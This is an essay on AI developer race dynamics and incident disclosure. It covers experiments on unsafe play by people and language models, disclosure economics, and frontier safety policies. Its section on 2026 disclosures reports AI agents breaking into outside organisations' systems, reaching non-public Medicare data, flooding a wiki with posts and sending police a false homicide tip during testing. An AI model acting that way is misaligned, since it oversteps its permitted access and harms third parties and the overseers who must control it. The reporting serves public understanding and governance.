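The race lasts nine rounds on average, so we can work out what two players would earn if each had to play safe every round or unsafe every round.

| Average earnings | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
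| Break-even belief | None | 68% | 3% |

Mutual safe play is an equilibrium of this simplified game when the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, because a player who switched to unsafe play would gain nothing. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at most 92.1%. Between these thresholds, each player does best by matching the other, so the 60% and 90% groups were playing assurance games. At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does.

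Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even belief from 68% to 3%. At 90%, a player should play safe even if it is almost certain that its rival won't, since winning unsafely is nearly worthless. Yet people played unsafe as often at 90% as at 60%. They may have paid little attention to the payoffs, or they may have seen that they had more than these two options.

A player can exploit an always-safe rival with a single unsafe move, which puts it half a step ahead at the finish and wins it the whole prize. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of losing the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two rules that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these rules added, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium is the copying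 rule that starts safe. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of always being unsafe and the copying rule that starts unsafe. Two players who both use that copying rule behave almost the same as two always-unsafe players.

With strong imitation, the evolutionary version of this four-rule game predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost no unsafe play at 90%. People's choices were far from these predictions. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by making imitation so weak that a player copies someone earning 50 points more only 62% of the time. A model that noisy will put unsafe play near the middle almost regardless of its other assumptions, so the fit is weak evidence for the four rules.

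### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, a group that included both experimenters, had seven language models race against copies of themselves in the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares 60 players per model with 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

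The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for the five models with published figures at each risk level, based on ten races each. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
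| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, which is much closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than anything people did. Its play was also far more uniform than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns, so a model can come close to people's average without playing as they do.

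Companies may already ask language models for advice on strategy. Pham and colleagues did not test advice, but their results suggest that the advice a company gets on whether to match a rival's speed could depend more on which model it asks than on how dangerous the race is. A chief executive who tells the model she likes risk may also get riskier advice. When the researchers described the company's executive to the models on a six-step scale from cautious to risk-seeking, moving from the lowest step to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

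It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers showed it the payoffs and risks of each move, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%. A plausible series of moves is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned through the race.

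If several developers consulted the same model, their choices might become more alike. As in the earlier example with five developers, each would then need less confidence in its rivals for restraint to be the better choice. A shared model that tended to recommend caution could therefore help sustain restraint, while one that played like the Gemini models would make it more likely that all the developers race.

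Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Unsafe play therefore did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. These were small pilot studies, and adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

### Why large groups fail

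Classic experiments with people found a much larger effect of group size. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked each member of a group to pick a whole number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as a level of effort or care. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person therefore earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1, but a person who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 earned only 10 cents.

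Nobody in this game can gain by being less careful than the rest, so it lacks the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. If the others all pick 7, the best choice is 7. Even so, within a few rounds the lowest number in every group of 14 to 16 people was 1. Hardly anyone picked 1 at first, but some picked middling numbers, and those who had picked higher ones lost money and lowered their choices. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

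Much of the difference between pairs and large groups comes from how confident a player must be in the others. For someone choosing between 7 and 1, picking 7 is better if the chance that everybody else picks 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to pick 7, while 14 others who choose independently each have to be more than about 95% likely to. Patience also helps more in a pair. A player who keeps picking 7 for a few rounds can show a doubtful partner that it is safe to pick a higher number, but in a group of 15 this achieves nothing if anybody else stays at 1.

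Van Huyck and colleagues also tried removing the 10-cent charge for higher numbers. Most people in the large groups then moved to 7, since a high number no longer cost them anything if somebody else chose a low one. When the researchers restored the charge, the groups fell back towards 1. Removing the charge worked much as deposit insurance did in Merton's account of bank runs.

The 1990 experiments tested no group sizes between two and 14, and the number of leading AI developers falls within that range. The experiments also assume, like the earlier example with five developers, that one careless member can spoil the result for everyone. The participants could not exchange messages, which often help players coordinate in games of this kind.

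### Boards, investors and years to decide

The race participants had two minutes for each move and were playing for a few pounds, while a developer may take months over a decision that commits billions of dollars. A developer's board and lawyers might restrain an executive who wants to hit back at a rival, or its investors might insist on matching the rival's release when the executive would rather wait. The experiments don't show which is more common, because each player decided alone and answered to nobody. Each participant also played against a stranger they would never knowingly meet again, whereas executives at rival companies know one another, hire each other's staff and expect to compete for years, so they have more reason to protect a reputation for restraint.

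The race experiment also differed from real AI development in that only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the risk by losing. Falling behind does not protect a developer if its rival's system causes a disaster that harms everyone. That risk could make the developer more eager for its rival to slow down, or more eager to overtake a rival it considers careless.

The game also labelled every move safe or unsafe, and after each round participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Real developers disagree about which steps are unsafe, and most of what they know about a rival's safety work is what the rival has chosen to publish.

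## Why a developer reports bad news or withholds it

If a developer publishes nothing about the dangers of its latest model, it may have found none, found some and kept quiet, or never looked. Rivals and customers have to guess which. Economists have studied this kind of problem for more than forty years, usually in the case of a seller who knows more about the product than the buyers do, and some of their early results were optimistic.

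Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers might disclose nearly everything even if no law required it. This happens only if buyers can check what a seller reports, so that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie, and if buyers treat silence as bad news.

### What readers infer from silence

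Suppose every developer has tested its model for a danger and scored the severity at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with each score equally likely. Customers can verify any score that a developer publishes, and each developer wants them to think its score is low. If nobody published, customers would assume an average score of 2, so developers with a 0 or a 1 would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then have scores of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, so those with a 2 would publish too. The remaining average would be 3.5, so those with a 3 would publish as well. Only developers with a 4 would stay silent, and customers would infer their score from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

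Companies keep plenty of bad news to themselves, even though most theories in the mid-1980s concluded that full disclosure was best whenever announcements were credible, according to *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986). *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tried to explain why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings, such as an earnings forecast. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

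The same doubt stops the unravelling among AI developers if, say, only half of them have tested and the others can't prove that they haven't. The untested half have an average severity of 2. If developers that scored 3 or 4 keep quiet, they make up another 20% of all developers and average 3.5. The expected severity of a silent developer is then (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.5)/0.7, or about 2.4. A developer that scored 2 does better to publish, but one that scored 3 or 4 does better to stay silent, since it can't be told apart from those that never tested.

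| Share of developers that test | Severity that silence suggests | Scores that developers hide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 3 and 4 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3 and 4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 100% | 4 | None (a developer gains nothing by hiding a 4) |

Developers with a 3 start to publish once more than five in six developers test. Those with a 4 can hide until everyone does.

Readers' expectations can also determine whether developers test at all. Suppose a developer will pay for a test only if it lowers readers' estimate of its model's severity by more than one point on average. If readers assume that nobody tests, they rate a silent developer's model 2. A developer that tests anyway can publish a 0 or a 1 and hide anything worse, so readers will rate its model 1.4 on average. That improvement of 0.6 is too small to justify paying for the test. But if readers assume that everybody tests, they rate a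 silent developer's model 4, while the model of a developer that tests and publishes whatever it finds is rated 2 on average. The improvement is then large enough to justify the test. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as in the assurance games about restraint, and a shared expectation that everybody tests leads developers both to test and to publish the results.

All this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and experiments suggest that many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had one player privately see a number and either show it to a second player or withhold it. The second player earned more by guessing the number accurately, and the first earned more if the guess was high. The first players showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many of the second players were too trusting when they saw nothing, at least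 until they got repeated feedback on their guesses. What the first players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the second players to react, and on average they were right.

If every developer had tested but readers treated silence as a score of 2.5, developers with a worse score of 3 or 4 could look better than they were by keeping quiet. People who read safety reports get little of the feedback that helped in the laboratory, because they never learn about the incidents that developers withhold.

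Penalties for hiding bad news can lead people to hide it more often. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, considers a seller who must pay damages to buyers if he is caught withholding an estimate of his asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of catching him makes him disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when its seller is silent, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government should not have this effect, since buyers receive none of the money.

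### Who reports first

Readers also compare developers with one another, so reporting is itself a coordination problem. Suppose two developers have each had an embarrassing incident. A developer that reports loses 5 in business and reputation if the other stays quiet, and 2 if both report. A developer that stays quiet loses 8 if somebody else reveals its incident, and nothing otherwise. The chance that this happens is 30% if neither developer reports and 60% if the other one does, because journalists and legislators then start asking every developer the same questions.

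| What the developer loses on average | Other developer reports | Other developer keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| If it reports | 2 | 5 |
| If it keeps quiet | 4.8 | 2.4 |

This is an assurance game in which a developer does better to report if it thinks the chance that the other will report is above about 48%. A developer that puts the chance at 40% therefore keeps quiet. But once the other has reported, it does better to report too, so one report can lead to several. If the chance that somebody else reveals the incident is above 62.5% even when neither developer has reported, a developer does better to report whatever its rival does.

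In the example, both developers slightly prefer reporting together to keeping quiet together. If the initial chance of exposure were 20% instead of 30%, each would lose only 1.6 by keeping quiet together, and both would prefer that, even though the public would still want to know. Developers that trust one another could therefore use that trust to stay silent, whereas mutual trust about restraint mostly benefits everyone else too.

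### The disclosures of 2026

In 2026, several developers admitted that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got into other organisations' computers without permission or done other things online that nobody had told them to do, mostly during training or testing.

| Incident | When the public learned | Who spoke first | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 16 to 21 | Hugging Face | The victim noticed the break-in |
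| Anthropic and three organisations | July 30 | Anthropic | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | August | Meta | It followed a contractor's warning to developers in late July |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | September 4 | Outside researchers | They found the agents' posts |
| Google and three companies | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal* | The newspaper asked Google about it |
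| OpenAI and the Australian government | Late September | Australia's prime minister | OpenAI had emailed an agency on September 10 |
| Anthropic and US government websites | October 9 | Philadelphia's police, for one of the cases | Anthropic had found the cases in late September and notified those affected |

In the first case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems but did not say who, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. The break-in was already public by then, so OpenAI could decide only whether to name itself before somebody else did.

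Anthropic's disclosure is much better evidence that one report can lead to another. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins and encouraged other developers to search too. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, and Anthropic still had one of them to contact when it published.

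Being second may have reduced the blame Anthropic received. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) introduced the news as the latest in a series and mentioned OpenAI's case in its second sentence. A reader would probably have concluded that the industry had a problem, not just Anthropic. However, headlines are weak evidence of what customers did, and nobody knows how the press would have treated Anthropic if it had gone first.

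Disclosing second also brought scrutiny. In August, Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic an oversight letter that listed the company's incidents alongside another that the UK's AI Security Institute had revealed on August 4. After OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic again, cited that report, and asked what Anthropic was doing about its own internal model and training runs. A detailed report by one developer can become the standard that legislators apply to the next. This pressures other developers to be as open, but it might also persuade a developer that has disclosed nothing to stay silent.

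In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than one of the original models in a simulated repeat of that model's incident, but still at concerning rates. A company that wanted only to limit the damage could have reported the improvement and left out that the rates were still concerning.

### A norm, the press or one contractor?

Several of the disclosed incidents had a common source, so this series of disclosures may not mean that a norm of reporting is taking hold. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Google's model broke into three companies, and it was also involved in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July.

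The developers learned of similar incidents at about the same time, and each knew that at least one outside company also knew about its own. This made exposure more likely for all of them, so their decisions to disclose were not independent. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in tests that other firms run, or how often developers report those.

The contractor's warning can't explain everything, because Google received it too and said nothing in public for about seven weeks. It confirmed the incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and that it compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies pay outsiders to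 find their weaknesses. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Google had notified authorities.

Google's silence is some evidence against the idea that once one developer reports, others readily follow. By mid-August, three of its rivals had already reported similar incidents, so Google would have drawn little blame for doing the same. In the numerical example, a developer in this position keeps quiet only if it puts the chance of exposure below 25%. Google may have thought exposure was that unlikely, or it may sincerely have thought there was nothing to report. If the second explanation is right, the developers lacked the shared understanding of what deserves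 a report that a reporting norm needs.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing its agents' involvement in the German wiki episode. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had been nearly dormant for a decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents were involved and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's officials had known about the episode, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

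Outsiders spoke first about Hugging Face, the wiki and Google's incidents, and exposure most easily explains the timing of all three admissions. The Australian government's case is harder to explain this way. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, at most 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

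Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI therefore reported something it could probably have kept to itself, though it did so late, privately, and while the press was already investigating it.

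The same hearing showed how much it can cost to find bad news. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for incidents, and it had notified over 100 organisations. A developer that never searches saves this money and has fewer incidents to report. Readers who hear of many incidents at OpenAI and few at a rival can't tell whether the rival is safer or has just searched less. The same doubt stops the unravelling in Dye's model.

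Signs of a norm grew stronger from mid-September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, set out what the company would report in future and added six new cases. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case, and OpenAI is to publish ready cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. The company also wrote that there was "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for such reports, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and hoped that others would help create one. Two days later, however, Google made its admission only because a newspaper had asked.

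Anthropic's disclosure on October 9 is the best example of prompt reporting in the series. The company had found the cases in late September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. But in one case, a model had sent a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia's police in July, more than two months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The company was also about to file for its sale of shares. By then habit, scrutiny and securities law all favoured disclosure, and we can't tell from the October case how much each contributed.

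In response to Anthropic's report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that notification was not optional for any AI company, but its statement named no penalty, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes. A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A developer that accepted this definition could no longer justify withholding such an incident by saying that it had caused no harm.

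### What developers publish and what the law requires

Honest reporting covers more than incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about the data, computing power, testing and use of their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are only roughly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added new companies.

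The researchers give no credit for information a company withholds, so they treat silence much as the unravelling argument requires. That evidently hasn't been enough to make most companies publish. The leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid being embarrassed by a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, what each company publishes depends on what the others do, and the average score could fall as easily as rise.

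Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious incidents.

| Law | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
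| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Few of the incidents of 2026 would clearly have triggered these duties. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's law generally covers an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

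The European rules are somewhat broader. Their deadline is vague, but a code of practice that OpenAI and several other developers have signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. Some proposals for new laws would not have covered the tests at all. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrows from nuclear power and aviation, but covers only AI systems that developers have already deployed.

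A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner. If a 15-day rule like California's had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27 at the latest, two weeks earlier than it did. The weeks between the breach and its discovery would not have counted toward the deadline. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents. The federal agencies recommend logs that nobody can alter undetected, but that practice is voluntary.

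These laws don't necessarily keep rivals informed, either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous summaries of them. This protects a developer from some of the blame for reporting first. But competitors can't tell from the summaries who reported what, so they learn little about whether a particular rival is honest.

### How nuclear operators came to report to one another

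American nuclear operators have shared bad news among themselves since the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The accident became serious when a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the staff made a similar mistake but caught it. Nobody had clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

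By the end of 1979, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Askell and colleagues used as their example of a shared downside. INPO collects reports of mishaps and near misses from every American plant, looks for patterns, and warns the other plants. It also sends a team of inspectors, including engineers on loan from other companies, to each plant every couple of years. The team gives its findings and a grade to the plant's owner but does not publish them.

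In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why this worked. After Three Mile Island, the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so each had a strong reason to care about the others' mistakes. INPO's president told the assembled chief executives how their plants compared, and few wanted to come last in front of their peers. The grades also affected what a company paid for insurance.

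Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator, which, unlike INPO, could close a plant.

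Confidentiality mattered too. INPO shared its reports on mishaps with the regulator on condition that they stay private, and a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued to obtain them. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the regulator keep them secret because companies had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. A plant manager could therefore describe a mistake candidly without making the description available to the press.

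The system has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the government's had stopped it. American plants became more reliable after 1979, but the regulator tightened its rules in the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

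AI developers share some of these conditions. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any developer could damage them all. Some developers have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, though Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body that would issue guidelines on incident reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

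The biggest difference between AI developers and nuclear operators is competition. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio didn't lose customers to one in Pennsylvania when it admitted that a valve had stuck. An AI developer can lose customers by admitting a failure, and a detailed description of the failure may also show competitors how its systems work. AI developers also have no regulator that can shut them down the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

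Liability also discourages honest reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Confidentiality like INPO's would ease this problem while still letting developers learn from one another's failures and judge one another's honesty. But customers and legislators would not see the reports, so they could not distinguish a developer that had disclosed everything to its peers from one that had kept quiet.

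## Promises of restraint that depend on rivals

Rivals can learn from a developer's incident reports what has already gone wrong. To decide how fast to move, they also need some idea of how cautious the developer will be in the future, and its published safety policy is the best written evidence of that. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. In most of them, the developer promises to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also written down how a rival's conduct could change what they do.

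OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that sincerely made this promise would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival, and so almost no reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI decides which rivals are careful and how close they are to AGI. At Davos, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he expected AGI within one to two years. OpenAI's promise would apply to Anthropic only if OpenAI agreed with that forecast, thought Anthropic would reach AGI first, and considered it safety-conscious.

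The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer principles contain no such promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most dangerous capabilities, if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause may not survive, because *OpenAI to rewrite its safety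 rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of AI models a "collective-action problem", since one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that some safeguards reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it therefore considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

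Making restraint depend on rivals is reasonable for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon could already get it from a rival's model. It is less reasonable for a system that might escape its developer's control, because each additional system of this kind adds another chance of disaster. Google DeepMind seems to accept this distinction, since it doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for releasing a model that could dangerously speed up AI research.

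Its security rule is looser, because the company may accept any protection against theft that matches or exceeds what other developers give to similar models. If every developer used this test, they would all pass it at any level of protection they shared, even a very low one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an exception for rivals only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a footnote about competitors in general. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* prints the two versions side by side. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have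 to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was otherwise firm. It said that if a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. The company now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

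Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests had been too ambiguous to show that a model had definitely crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for action by others. Governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

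Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further than the two-developer example, in which the lone restrainer gets a payoff of 1. It claims that a lone pause could make the whole world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this happens depends on how much better the careful developer is than the rest. In Gan's model, where the companies are identical, one company's slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. A lone pause would do harm on balance only if the loss of safety research outweighed this reduction.

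Critics replied that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on rivals, it could have said so plainly from the start, and that people had relied on the promise as written. Defenders of the change pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals were careless. The text supports both sides, because it included the exception but only in a footnote. The timing favours the critics, because Anthropic gave up the promise when it thought the exception would probably apply later. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

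Withdrawing a promise before it has to be kept has some merit. A developer that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it, particularly when the tests are ambiguous. A promise the developer expects to break might therefore make its reports less honest. But if a developer can withdraw any promise that looks burdensome, its rivals have little reason to believe the next one.

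The latest version available, 3.4 of July 2026, contains three commitments about competitors.

| What Anthropic believes about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has or is about to have one | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
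| It has strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to |
| It has strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

For the first two, "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is helping to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is far ahead is unusual, since in Fudenberg and Koh's example a profit-maximising leader with a large lead keeps racing.

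The commitment to match careful competitors fits an assurance game, but it requires Anthropic to have strong evidence that *all* of them are careful. To be 95% sure that four competitors are all careful, if they choose independently, Anthropic would need to be almost 99% sure of each. The table also omits the most likely case, in which several competitors are close behind and Anthropic doesn't know how careful they are. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. In a note on the April update, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

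Developers could still race even if all of them adopted the commitment to match careful competitors. Suppose developer A promises to restrain itself once it has strong evidence that developer B is doing so, and B makes the same promise about A. Both could restrain themselves, but they could also both race without breaking their promises, because neither would see the evidence it is waiting for. To avoid this, one of them has to restrain itself first, or both have to start on a signal that doesn't depend on what either has already done.

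### Would a developer that plans to race promise restraint?

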